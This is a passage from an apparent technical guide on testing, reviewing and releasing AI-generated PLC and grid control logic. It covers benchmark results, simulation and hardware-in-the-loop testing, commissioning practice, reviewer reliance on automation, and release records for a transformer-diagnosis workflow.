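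To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues used eight language models and four generation methods to write programs for 301 tasks, then compared the programs with hidden reference programs after every scan. About 84 percent of the programs compiled, but only 72 percent matched the reference throughout. They examined 157 failures in detail. Comparing only the final scan would have missed 98 of them, and comparing every fifth scan would have missed 34. When a model generated the code directly, the pass rate fell from 87 percent for tasks whose reference programs had up to 20 lines to 49 percent for those with more than 80.

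The inputs in these tests came from prepared lists, so they could not show what happens when equipment responds late. Suppose a gripper has to hold a workpiece before a lift raises it. A generated program might use a fixed wait:

```
Grip := TRUE;
Timer(IN := Grip, PT := T#150ms);
Lift := Timer.Q;
```

In one PLCWorld task, the gripper takes between 0.10 and 0.20 seconds to close. The program works if the gripper closes in 0.12 seconds, but if it takes 0.18 seconds, the lift rises without the workpiece. The commands are in the right order both times, so an engineer could prove that the lift never starts before the grip command and still miss this failure.

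A safer program waits for the sensor that confirms the gripper is holding the workpiece, and raises an alarm if the signal does not arrive in time. To find the error, the engineer has to simulate the equipment's fastest and slowest responses, because a single run at a typical speed could easily pass.

### SemaPLC's runtime tests

Tu and colleagues tested whether generated code works inside a complete PLC project. They adapted 65 tasks from ABB's Spec2Control plant narratives. Each task requires writing the logic for one section of a plant, using the project's existing function blocks and declarations.

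The researchers ran each generated program and a hidden reference program under up to six scenarios, including normal operation, readings outside their limits, and flipped yes/no inputs. The score is the average share of process outputs whose recorded values all match the reference exactly. A program that doesn't compile or run scores zero.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model, they added SemaPLC's checks one at a time:

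| Checks available while writing the code | Score out of 100 | Compiled | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 64.6% | 34,000 |
| Review against the requirement | 30.3 | 70.8% | 60,000 |
| Review and compilation | 43.7 | 83.1% | 74,000 |
| Review, compilation and runtime tests | 54.1 | 84.6% | 129,000 |

The runtime tests raised the score by 10.4 points, although hardly any more programs compiled. Tu and colleagues take this as evidence that observing outputs is valuable. But part of the gain may have come from getting programs to run at all, since the share of results lost because a program was not built or did not run also fell, from 19.7 to 3.3 percent. They tested only one model and one order of checks, so the gain from each check could differ in another setup.

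With all the checks in place, 18.2 percent of the results failed because a required output was missing, which often means that nothing in the program drives it. Another 24.4 percent failed because values were wrong, and about seven in ten of these failures occurred when a reading was outside its limits. An engineer with little time for testing should therefore not spend most of it on normal operation. The score excludes alarm and fault outputs, which need their own tests.

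Across seven language models, SemaPLC averaged 52.2, compared with 31.4 for AutoPLC, the next best system. Even so, nearly half the results were failures.

#### The refinery setpoint

One task, from a coking refinery, requires the controller to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow is low and 2500 when the flow transmitter fails. If both conditions occur, the transmitter fault takes priority.

The programs from LLM4PLC and AutoPLC didn't compile. Agents4PLC's program compiled but reversed the priority. SemaPLC's first version also compiled but passed the same fixed setpoint to the control block for both conditions. When SemaPLC forced a low-flow signal in a running test copy, the setpoint was 2500 instead of 500.

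The language model then changed the code to select the setpoint according to the cause, and SemaPLC compiled it and ran the checks again. Tu and colleagues report that the low-flow and fault cases both gave the right value. An engineer should make sure the tests also include both conditions at once, because the priority between them matters only then.

SemaPLC could find this error only because it had correctly derived the expected value of 500 from the requirement.

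### PLCWorld's simulated plants

Kim and colleagues judge programs by what happens to the equipment and workpieces. In PLCWorld, the program runs for one scan, the simulated plant moves, and the new positions determine the sensor readings for the next scan. A program fails if the workpiece is in the wrong place, even if the program reports "finished".

The benchmark has 100 tasks in motion control and material handling. Each runs under several conditions, such as a slower gripper or a different starting position, which makes 473 task–condition pairs. Easy tasks involve one basic function, medium tasks require several functions of a single job to work together, and hard tasks involve independent jobs that share equipment.

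Four automation practitioners reviewed the task descriptions, and the researchers revised 18 of them. The researchers also wrote 542 deliberately faulty programs to test the rules PLCWorld uses to judge a run. Each program triggered its target rule in at least one condition.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of the easy cases, 84.09 percent of the medium ones and 24.51 percent of the hard ones. Coordination may not be the only cause of the drop on hard cases, since hard motion-control tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for easy ones.

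Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs completed the task in 758 cases but broke a safety rule in 71 of them, for example by moving a device when an interlock prohibited it. An engineer should therefore record task success and safety violations separately.

Kim and colleagues also tested four systems that generate code and then check it, all with GPT-5.5:

| Method | Task success | Execution gap |
|---|---|---|
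| GPT-5.5 alone, comparison run | 61.1% | 39.2% |
| LLM4PLC | 57.9% | 44.3% |
| Agents4PLC | 52.9% | 48.8% |
| AutoPLC | 63.0% | 40.7% |
| SemaPLC | 55.4% | 45.5% |

None of the four gave a consistent gain. Their overall success differed so little from the comparison run's that the choice of tasks could explain the differences. SemaPLC's lead in its developers' tests therefore did not carry over to these simulated plants.

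The execution gap measures how often a program goes wrong after passing an earlier check:

```
                 accepted cases with a failed task or a safety violation
execution gap = ---------------------------------------------------------
                                  all accepted cases
```

The earlier check in these results covered only format and interface. It confirmed that a program had the required structure, declared its inputs and outputs with the right types, did not write to its inputs and used only supported language features. Across three runs of GPT-5.5 alone, 1,393 cases passed this check, and 520 of them (37.33 percent) went wrong. This figure does not show how often formally proved programs fail.

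According to Agents4PLC's own records, only 11 of its 100 programs passed model checking of their properties. Those 11 succeeded in 37 of 40 cases and broke no safety rule. Another 69 timed out during the checks and succeeded in 148 of 354 cases. The two groups had different tasks, so the proofs may not explain the difference.

Doubling the time allowed for completion led to success in only 45 of 2,429 cases where a program had missed a deadline. In many of the others, the program may have been waiting for a signal that could never arrive.

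#### A sensor misread in both the code and the properties

All three failures among the formally checked Agents4PLC cases came from one program, which was meant to release a workpiece from a gripper onto a receiver. The input X22 comes on when the receiver has received the workpiece, but the language model wrote the program as if X22 meant that the receiver was ready, so the program opened the gripper only if X22 was on.

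The generated properties contained the same mistake. One made the command to open the gripper depend on X22, and another required X22 to be on whenever the program commanded the gripper to open before the task was complete. The program satisfied both, so it passed model checking.

In the simulated plant, X22 could come on only after the gripper had released the workpiece. The program waited for X22 with the gripper still closed, so it could never finish. The gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the three conditions, and nothing unsafe happened.

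The model checker had no model of the plant, so the sensor input X22 could take any value at any time. This assumption is cautious when proving that something dangerous never happens, because it covers more situations than the plant can produce. But it can also make a deadlocked task appear able to finish, because the check includes runs in which X22 comes on by itself. A rule keeping X22 off until the gripper releases the workpiece would have exposed the deadlock, although writing that rule would have required someone to interpret the sensor correctly.

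PLCWorld found the error because its developers built the plant model independently of the generated program. If the same language model had written the simulator, it could have made X22 mean "ready" there too, and the task would have succeeded. A person who knows the equipment should therefore check the meaning of every sensor in the plant model.

#### Limits of the PLCWorld results

The tasks come from manufacturing, so the success rates may not apply to substations or waterworks. Kim and colleagues also had to adapt the four systems. They rebuilt Agents4PLC from its published description, removed human feedback from LLM4PLC, and left out a part of AutoPLC that needs correct example programs. Each system ran only once on the full benchmark.

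The researchers have not compared their plant model with measurements from physical equipment. The model doesn't simulate contact forces, so it might not reveal that a heavy workpiece slips out of a closed gripper. Logic that passes the simulation should then be tested on hardware.

### Replaying recorded events

Utilities can test new grid logic on recordings of past events before connecting it to anything. GE Vernova (2025) offers this testing for protection relays, the devices that detect faults and trip circuit breakers. Its laboratories play back a library of historical faults to check changed settings.

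For the transformer workflow, the engineer can use old laboratory reports. Whether they reveal the six planted defects depends on the samples:

| Defect | Old sample that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Ethylene/ethane ratio of exactly 3, with very little acetylene |
| "Normal" by default | Codes 0-0-0 or 0-1-1 |
| Exchanged conclusions | Codes 0-1-0 or 0-2-0 |
| Contradictory condition | Acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 3 |
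| Missing acetylene reading | A report with a dash for acetylene |
| Misread threshold | Acetylene/ethylene ratio of at least 0.1 and below 1, from a transformer in which an inspection found a discharge |

The engineer should replay the original reports, because a database may already have turned the dashes into zeros.

A recording can't respond to the logic being tested. Suppose the breaker in an old recording opened after 100 milliseconds, but the new logic orders it to open after 60. The recorded fault current still continues for another 40 milliseconds, so the later readings don't show what would have happened under the new logic. This doesn't matter for the transformer workflow, whose diagnosis has no effect on the gas readings, but logic that operates equipment needs to be tested against a simulation that responds to its commands.

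### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, the real controller runs the logic while a computer simulates the equipment in real time. The simulator sends the controller the signals it would receive from the plant and responds to the controller's commands. The test therefore includes the controller's actual arithmetic, scan time and communication delays, which a test on an ordinary computer may not reproduce accurately.

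*Lessons Learned From Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Microgrid Control Systems* (Limpaecher, Salcedo and colleagues, 2017) recommends such tests for microgrids, small power networks that can run on their own. The tests can include situations that are too risky or impossible to create in the field. T&D World's *KEMA Labs Validates Grid Protection Using HIL Testing* also recommends them for checking protection relays across a wide range of operating conditions before commissioning.

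Test results are only as reliable as the simulation of the grid. According to SEL's *Control Systems Hardware-in-the-Loop (HIL) Testing*, the company's specialists use field data to check that the simulated response to a disturbance reasonably matches the measured one. An engineer should require this comparison before relying on a passing result. SEL makes grid control equipment and sells these tests, so its account is not independent evidence of how many errors the tests find.

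An AI agent that can load programs onto hardware creates another risk at this stage. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (2026) describes a PLC programming agent with four levels of access: Chat, Code, Compile and Deploy. The paper warns that an uncontrolled action on hardware can cause physical damage and stop production. A utility using such an agent should withhold the Deploy level and have an engineer load each version.

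### Factory and site acceptance

In a factory acceptance test, the supplier demonstrates the finished system before delivery. *Lessons Learned From Hardware-in-the-Loop Testing of Microgrid Control & Protection Systems* (Manson, 2017) lists such tests as part of SEL's work on a microgrid controller. SEL also ran the network model on a real-time simulator for that work. Tests after installation check the equipment together with the wiring and instruments on site.

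Site tests matter even if the logic is correct. FERC and NERC's *Joint Review of Protection System Commissioning Programs* (2021), by the US energy regulator and the body that oversees grid reliability, estimates that commissioning should have caught the problems behind 18 to 36 percent of recorded protection misoperations. The review describes several kinds of test:

- **Acceptance tests** check individual devices, including a relay's firmware version, inputs and outputs.
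- **Functional tests** operate the contacts and switches systematically to confirm that the whole scheme responds correctly and does nothing unintended.
- **End-to-end tests** apply synchronised fault signals at both ends of a power line to test the relays and the communication between them.
- **In-service tests** compare measurements under normal voltage and current with the expected values.

In one case, workers followed outdated drawings and connected a replacement relay to the wrong cable, which led to a false breaker-failure action at a power station. A functional test might have caught this. In another, protection on a 345-kilovolt line operated for a fault outside the line because signals between its ends had excessive or unequal delays. An end-to-end test might have found the problem. Comparing the code with its source model would not reveal either error.

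One of the companies reviewed tested only phase-A-to-earth faults and three-phase faults, so a mistake in the logic for phase B or C could have gone unnoticed. This is a particular concern with generated code because a language model may write three nearly identical blocks and use the wrong signal in one.

FERC and NERC also recommend a log of every temporary switch position, jumper and shorting block, with the time, the person who made the change and when the equipment returned to normal. For a PLC, the log should include every input that an engineer has forced to a fixed value. Equipment does not count as fully commissioned until it has passed operational checks at normal voltage and current. The review advises companies to use commissioning staff who did not design or install the system, because people are more likely to notice others' mistakes than their own.

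### Running alongside operators

After these tests, the logic can run on live data while operators and the existing system continue to control the equipment. The logic's outputs are only recorded.

The Texas grid operator ERCOT introduced new dispatch software this way. ERCOT's *Market Trials and Transition Planning Document* (2024) required factory acceptance tests before the trials. In the open-loop stage, power companies sent the new system realistic data so they could "observe, but not follow" its instructions. In the closed-loop stage, they followed its instructions during short live tests. The same procedure would suit AI-generated logic, although ERCOT's software did not come from a language model.

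The plan set conditions for leaving each stage. At least 95 percent of the companies had to submit market data successfully in the initial tests, and 98 percent had to pass the tests of telemetry, the live data exchanged with ERCOT. The target for the open-loop and closed-loop stages was 100 percent, with plans to deal with any exceptions. These percentages measure the companies' readiness more than the quality of the software's decisions. To leave the closed-loop stage, ERCOT also had to control the grid's frequency successfully and find no problem that would threaten reliability.

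In August 2025, ERCOT's *Live production two-hour test for RTC+B closed-loop frequency control* (2025) announced that testing had met the criteria for a first live test on September 11, which the control room would coordinate by telephone. To limit the risk, companies were to arrange their offers so that the old and new systems would give the same instructions as far as possible. This also made the test less likely to expose a difference between the systems. ERCOT (2025) then scheduled another open-loop test for October 16, with unscripted offers and no physical dispatch, before a second live test on October 30. According to Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026), the system went into service on December 5, and the real-time market ran smoothly at first.

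For the transformer workflow, a specialist should again record each diagnosis before seeing the workflow's result. The specialist and the engineer responsible for the workflow should then investigate every case where the diagnosis and the result differ.

Running the logic alongside specialists is a slow way to find rare errors. Suppose a utility takes 500 oil samples a year, and the ethylene and ethane readings are all whole numbers from 10 to 99. If every pair of readings were equally likely, an ethylene-to-ethane ratio of exactly 3 would occur only once or twice a year. A month without errors therefore provides very little evidence that the logic handles that boundary correctly, and the utility should decide when to end the trial based on the situations covered as well as the time elapsed.

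#### Moving on and withdrawing

ERCOT's plan gives no conditions for stopping a live test and returning to the old system. An engineer should write these down before the test, along with the name of the person who can order the return. The following criteria would suit generated grid logic:

| Stage | Move on when | Stop or go back when |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded events | Every event gives the expected response, or a specialist has explained the difference | The logic misses a fault or acts without one |
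| Hardware-in-the-loop | The simulated grid matches field recordings, and the logic passes every scenario, including slow and failed equipment | The logic breaks a safety limit, or the simulated grid proves inaccurate |
| Factory acceptance | The version intended for release passes all agreed tests on the actual controller | A test fails, or someone changes the program or settings |
| Site acceptance | Every signal has the right source and value, and nobody has left a temporary change in place | A reading, connection or response differs from the approved design |
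| Running without authority | The trial has covered the agreed situations, and specialists have resolved every disagreement | The logic would have issued a dangerous command or missed a serious fault |
| Short live tests | Operators have kept the equipment within its limits throughout | The equipment approaches a limit, a required signal fails or an operator asks to stop |

Switching back to the old program needs its own test. If the new logic has closed a valve that the old program still records as open, the old program could issue the wrong command when it takes over, even though both programs work correctly by themselves. Engineers should practise switching back on the simulator, both in the middle of an operation and when the equipment is idle.

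## Human review and sign-off

Before control logic goes into service, a named person has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. This sign-off adds little if the person only confirms that the automatic checks passed. The reviewer's most important work is to question the assumptions behind those checks.

One such question is whether the source applies to the equipment. The three-ratio tables are for transformers filled with mineral oil. In a transformer filled with a vegetable-based ester, the gases may form in different proportions. The equivalence check and the test cases would still pass, because both compare the workflow with a method that doesn't suit that transformer.

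Reviewers also need to judge whether the defaults are safe. A model checker can prove that a valve closes when its controller loses a signal. Closing is probably right for the acid valve in the reactor example, but for a cooling-water valve it could be the most dangerous response.

The reviewer also judges whether an omission matters. For example, a source model with no test for gas from a leaking tap changer is adequate only for a transformer without a tap changer.

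### What practitioners found in PLCWorld's specifications

Four practitioners, each with at least five years' experience in industrial control, found problems that led Kim and colleagues to revise 18 of PLCWorld's 100 task descriptions. The reviewers did not see the reference programs or the rules for judging a run, so they had to work out for themselves what each task required.

One description limited what a program could do before it accepted a request, but did not clearly cover switching on a motor axis already at its target. The axis would not move, so a program could have switched it on early without breaking the rule as written. Another left unclear whether a job was complete before the packages had arrived and the handling devices had returned. A third seemed to require the devices to return in a fixed order, although other orders were also safe, so someone could have rejected a correct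 program because of it. Automatic checks based on these descriptions would have had the same problems.

The practitioners also rated six groups of tasks as a whole. All 24 ratings for the clarity of the completion and safety requirements were "appropriate", but in their notes on individual tasks, the practitioners identified three with unclear completion conditions. A utility should therefore ask reviewers to comment on each rule instead of rating the whole model.

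Some revisions matter only for a benchmark, such as clearer reasons for the difficulty levels of seven tasks. Kim and colleagues also do not estimate how many problems the practitioners missed.

### How many defects reviewers find

Experiments with planted defects can measure what reviewers miss. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and an AI agent that wrote the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not catch. The instructions stated that these checks covered only basic functionality.

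Participants corrected 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that the logic is correct.

The researchers traced how far each participant got:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
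| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Corrected it | 26 |

Participants corrected the other two defects in other ways. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where many participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its own work. For example, the code in a billing task ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five tasks, participants had evidence of the defect but did not understand it. An engineer could misread a solver's counterexample in the same way.

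Skill and effort both seem to affect whether programmers catch defects. The seven advanced programmers corrected 57 percent of the defects, while the six beginners corrected 17 percent. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. The share of defects corrected rose from 28 to 51 percent after participants saw their results for the first three tasks, although practice may explain part of the increase.

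These figures do not show how many errors a control engineer would miss. The tasks were short, and one participant said they felt low-stakes and that he would check important work more carefully. Professional developers did only somewhat better in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), finding a median of 50 percent of planted issues when they reviewed code without assistance. Most of the planted issues concerned the code's structure or documentation and did not cause wrong results.

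### Reliance on automated advice

Reviewers of generated logic usually also see automated results, such as a list of passed tests or comments from another language model. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of research on automation is the standard starting point for how such results affect people. It describes complacency, in which people monitor a system less closely because it usually works, and automation bias, in which they give its advice too much weight. Both affect experts as well as beginners. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the system did not flag.

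The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If approving control logic takes one click and rejecting it takes a two-page form, a utility should expect reviewers to approve some logic they should reject.

To measure how automated advice changes code review, Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers write 72 reviews, a third of them without assistance and a third starting from a review by GPT-4. The GPT-4 reviews identified an average of 42 percent of the planted issues. Developers who started from them kept 89 percent of the issues GPT-4 had raised, but found a median of only 50 percent of the planted ones. They reported more minor issues than developers working without assistance and saved no time.

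The advice also drew the developers' attention to the same parts of the code. Their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for unassisted developers. In the remaining third of the reviews, developers started from a list of every planted issue, presented as an automated review, and usually reported them all. A newer model than GPT-4 might therefore help more, but reviewers could still overlook any issues it missed.

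Developers may like automated reviews even if the reviews do not help them find serious defects. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) found in a field experiment at the company WirelessCar that developers generally preferred to start with an AI review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was.

Labelling code as AI-generated is not enough to make people review it well. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some sections of which were falsely labelled as written by a language model. Practitioners looked at the labelled sections for up to 60 percent longer, but their eye movements did not indicate a more thorough reading. The study did not measure how many defects the practitioners found. Fourteen used the prompt shown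 with the label, some as a requirement to check the code against, so it helps to give reviewers the relevant requirement next to the logic.

### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies and finds two faults. The policies expect people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, which most research suggests people cannot do reliably. They therefore create a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt a faulty algorithm and to blame the person supervising it when something goes wrong.

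Green writes about people who evaluate an algorithm's individual decisions, such as a judge who sees a defendant's risk score. An engineer who reviews control logic before release has an easier task because the logic is fixed and the engineer can take several days, run it again and ask a specialist.

There is also evidence that the design of a review affects how much people rely on AI. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research showing that people rely less on an AI recommendation if they have to decide before seeing it. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem. A reviewer can easily check a gas sample that exposes an error by calculating three ratios by hand. A long written argument that the workflow is correct is much harder to check.

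None of this shows that a particular utility's review works. Green wants agencies to provide evidence that their proposed oversight is effective before they adopt an algorithm, and a utility can apply the same standard to its own reviewers.

### A review procedure

A responsible engineer could organise the review in this order:

1. **Work out some answers first.** A transformer specialist completes the hand-worked test cases before seeing the workflow's results.
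2. **Review the source model before the workflow.** The specialist compares each threshold and default with the standard and the equipment's records. Kim and colleagues at Idaho National Laboratory follow this order when they have analysts approve a schema before software builds the fault tree.
3. **Compare the workflow's answers with the specialist's.** For every difference, someone finds out which answer is wrong and why.
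4. **Inspect counterexamples and unresolved checks.** The reviewer checks the explanation given for each counterexample and decides whether there is enough other evidence for each undecided property.
5. **Read any AI-written review last.** Tufano and colleagues suggest showing it only after reviewers have submitted their own comments.
6. **Record the decision and the reasons.** "Approved" does not tell a later engineer what the reviewer checked. "Approved the 'no diagnosis' result because the laboratory can repeat a sample within a week" does, and shows when the decision needs another look.

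### Diagrams, code, differences and worked cases

The reviewer can look at the logic in several forms, and each makes some errors easier to see. A diagram shows missing and extra branches, so it suits a specialist who doesn't program. But workflow software often hides the exact conditions in each step's settings. A box labeled "high ethylene/ethane ratio" looks the same whether its test is ">3" or "≥3".

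A reader can see the exact comparisons in the code but has to work out which ones matter and in what order they run. If the language model has left out a case, nothing in the code shows that it is missing.

A list of differences between two versions saves reviewers time after a small edit. It doesn't show errors present in both versions, and it helps little if the language model has rewritten the whole file to change one threshold. In that case, a counterexample from an equivalence check of the two versions is more useful.

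A worked case shows the reviewer a set of readings and the result. This is closest to how a specialist thinks about a transformer and requires no knowledge of the software, but the review covers only the cases someone chose.

The six planted defects call for different forms:

| Defect | Where a reviewer is most likely to see it | Why a reviewer might miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong boundary | Code next to the standard's table | ">3" looks like an ordinary threshold |
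| "Normal" by default | Diagram, or a worked case with codes 0-0-0 | A default result makes the workflow look complete |
| Exchanged conclusions | Worked case with codes 0-1-0 | Both fault names belong in the workflow |
| Contradictory condition | Worked case of arc discharge | The two conditions are in separate steps |
| Misread threshold | Source model next to the standard | The workflow agrees with the source model |
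| Missing acetylene reading | Worked case with a dash in the laboratory report | There is no branch to inspect |

A reviewer with time for only two of these should compare the source model with the standard and work through cases that include missing readings. In a workflow this small, the equivalence check can find the other errors.

### The load on reviewers

Language models can produce logic faster than people can review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double each engineer's output with AI, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). Ten months later, the company had almost reached its target. It was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had doubled.

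| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that the measure misses many defects and incidents. The measure would be especially weak evidence of the quality of protective logic, which may not have to act for years.

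The pattern may not be the same everywhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI software projects, where people reviewed about 80 percent of the changes that showed no sign of AI use. The review rate for AI-written changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor eliminated this gap, so a few people who submit many changes may account for much of it.

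The evidence is mixed on whether hurrying makes reviewers trust automation more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied on it more under time pressure and another in which they relied on it less. Either way, a reviewer in a hurry has less time to work out cases by hand.

Koziolek and colleagues reported a median of 42.8 minutes per section of a control narrative. At that rate, a reviewer who spends five hours a day on this work can check about seven sections. If a language model drafts 70 sections in an afternoon, one reviewer needs two working weeks to check them, and the utility has to allow for that time in the project schedule.

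### Measuring a review with planted defects

To find out how much a review misses, someone other than the reviewer can plant known defects in a copy of the logic. Suppose the reviewer finds 7 of 10 planted defects and 14 real ones. If the real defects are as hard to find as the planted ones, then:

```
share found          = 7 / 10   = 0.7
real defects present = 14 / 0.7 = 20
real defects left    = 20 − 14  = 6
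```

This estimate is rough. A reviewer who finds 7 of 10 planted defects could have a true detection rate between 35 and 93 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The code would then have contained 15 to 40 real defects, and with 14 found, 1 to 26 could remain. Planting more defects would narrow the range.

The assumption that planted and real defects are equally hard to find is a bigger problem. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants corrected 75 percent of the defects in the easiest task and 8 percent in the hardest. If the planted defects were like those in the easiest task and the real defects were like those in the hardest, a reviewer who found 75 percent of the planted defects and two real ones would estimate about three real defects in total, when there were probably about 25.

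Defects planted to test reviewers should resemble errors already found in generated logic. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026) describes a study in which 917 students worked with AI-written code that sometimes contained planted bugs. Most were small, local changes that resembled mistakes the students might meet in practice. For the transformer workflow, an engineer could plant a shifted threshold, two swapped results and a missing case. Some defects should also go in the source model, because defects in the workflow alone do not test whether the reviewer compares the model with the standard.

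The engineer should count the results separately for each kind of defect, since a reviewer may find every wrong threshold but no missing cases. After the review, the engineer discards the copy with the planted defects, so that none of them can reach the equipment, and corrects the real defects in the original.

### Adding a second reviewer

If two reviewers each miss 30 percent of the defects and their errors are independent, 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3) will get past both.

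But some defects are harder for everyone, like some parts of the problem in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Suppose half the defects are easy, with a 95 percent chance that each reviewer finds them, and half are hard, with a 45 percent chance. Each reviewer still finds 70 percent on average, but the share that both miss is:

```
half easy, half hard:  0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.55² ≈ 0.15
```

The second reviewer therefore leaves 15 percent of the defects undetected instead of 9.

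The overlap between two reviewers' lists can also give a misleading estimate of how many defects remain. With 20 defects of this kind, each reviewer would find about 14, and 11 would be on both lists. The usual estimate of the total multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap, which gives 14 × 14 / 11, or about 18. The reviewers have found 17 different defects between them, so they would expect one more when three remain.

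A utility can reduce the overlap by choosing reviewers who know different things, such as a transformer specialist and an automation engineer. They should write separate lists before they talk. The narrower range of comments in Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests that giving both reviewers the same AI review first would increase the overlap.

### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Some projects use a language model as the reviewer. In the Fault2Flow evaluation, Wang and colleagues used GPT-5 "to emulate expert evaluation" by simulating engineers who know both the fault-tree notation and n8n. GPT-5 scored readability on a scale from disorganised to highly readable and modular. A tidy workflow could get the top score on this scale even if its threshold were wrongly set to 1.0 instead of 0.1.

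A model told to act as an expert still lacks an expert's knowledge of the site. It has no information that a transformer contains ester, or that the laboratory writes a dash for a missing reading, unless someone puts it in the prompt. It may also misread something in the same way as the model that wrote the logic.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) illustrates the problem with small experiments. In the first, Claude reviewed five Python functions with textbook errors, such as a wrong century rule for leap years, and found all five errors in every run. Other functions broke a convention of their field that a reader could not infer from the code. One of them scheduled aircraft maintenance only when both flight hours and flight cycles had reached their limits, although reaching either limit should have been enough. The same error in control logic, "and" in place of "or", can disable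 an alarm. When four models reviewed functions that broke such conventions, detection ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the model and on how obscure the convention was. With only five functions per experiment, these results are examples more than reliable rates.

A model can still be a useful extra check after the human reviewers have finished. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many automated comments but reported that some were faulty or irrelevant. Pull requests also took longer to close on average. A person has to judge each comment, and the model's score should not count as one of the required approvals.

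### Signing or refusing

The person who signs needs the authority to refuse without proving a defect. If the reviewer cannot establish that a default is safe, that is reason enough. The project manager should not sign, because a refusal may delay the project. A utility also should not judge reviewers by how many versions they approve. The company that He and colleagues studied measured its progress by merged pull requests, and that number did not show that human review was declining.

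A useful record states what the reviewer examined and what remains open. For the copy of the transformer workflow that mishandles a missing acetylene reading, it might read as follows:

| Question | Reviewer's entry |
|---|---|
| Does the method apply? | Yes for transformers 1 to 14. Transformer 15 contains ester and is excluded. |
| Which answers did the specialist derive first? | Twenty samples. The workflow disagreed on one, a report with a dash for acetylene. |
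| Are any checks unresolved? | The equivalence proof treats readings as exact numbers. A script has tested the platform's rounding for all two-digit readings. |
| Is every default acceptable? | No. The workflow treats a missing acetylene reading as zero and can rule out a discharge. |
| Decision | Refused. The workflow must return "no diagnosis" in this case, and the engineer must repeat the checks on the corrected version. |

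## Release, applicable rules and later changes

In the sign-off example, the reviewer rejected the transformer workflow because it treated a missing acetylene reading as zero. Suppose an engineer has since added a branch that returns "no diagnosis" when the reading is missing, and has repeated the checks on the corrected version. Whoever decides on its release now needs all the evidence in one place and a list of the questions it doesn't answer.

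### The release record

The record begins with a claim specific enough to be proved wrong, which "the workflow is safe" is not. The claim names the version, the equipment and the use, for example that version 1.4, when used to advise a technician, gives the result in source model 2.1 for every oil report from transformers 1 to 14.

The engineer then lists the evidence for each part of the claim and the assumptions behind it. An assumption is a condition the checks depend on, such as the laboratory writing a dash for a gas it did not analyse. If the laboratory starts leaving the field blank instead, the tests with dashes no longer show how the workflow handles a missing reading.

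A filled-in record might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Source model 2.1 matches GB/T 7252-2001 | A clause or a named decision for every item; two people entered the thresholds separately | The transformers contain mineral oil |
| The workflow can give all eleven results | A gas sample and an execution log for each | The logs come from version 1.4 |
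| The workflow agrees with the source model | The solver found no difference; all 729 boundary cases matched | The field list assigns each reading to the right gas |
| Missing readings give "no diagnosis" | 243 cases with zero or missing readings; a replay of old reports with dashes | The laboratory keeps its report format |
| A specialist reaches the same results | Twenty samples worked out by hand | The samples resemble those in service |

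A second table lists what remains open:

| Unresolved item | Accepted by | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The standard's code table and its reprinted IEC ranges disagree about some discharges | Transformer specialist | The specialist checks every reported discharge |
| The utility has too few inspected transformers to measure the method's accuracy | Head of maintenance | A technician confirms each diagnosis before any work; review after one year |

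The decision could then read "Released for advice only. Any step that orders work automatically needs a new decision."

The person who accepts an open item should be responsible for its consequences. The engineer can explain why the accuracy is uncertain, but the head of maintenance has to decide, based on the diagnosis, whether to send out a crew or leave a transformer in service. Each accepted item also needs a condition or a review date, or a temporary gap can easily become permanent.

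The parts of the claim depend on one another. If the source model contains a misread threshold, passed tests later in the record do not make up for it.

### Tying the evidence to a version

Evidence about version 1.4 is little help in judging a file that someone has edited since. Tu and colleagues designed SemaPLC to cancel all earlier verdicts after any edit, so that nobody has to rely on the AI agent to predict which checks the edit affects.

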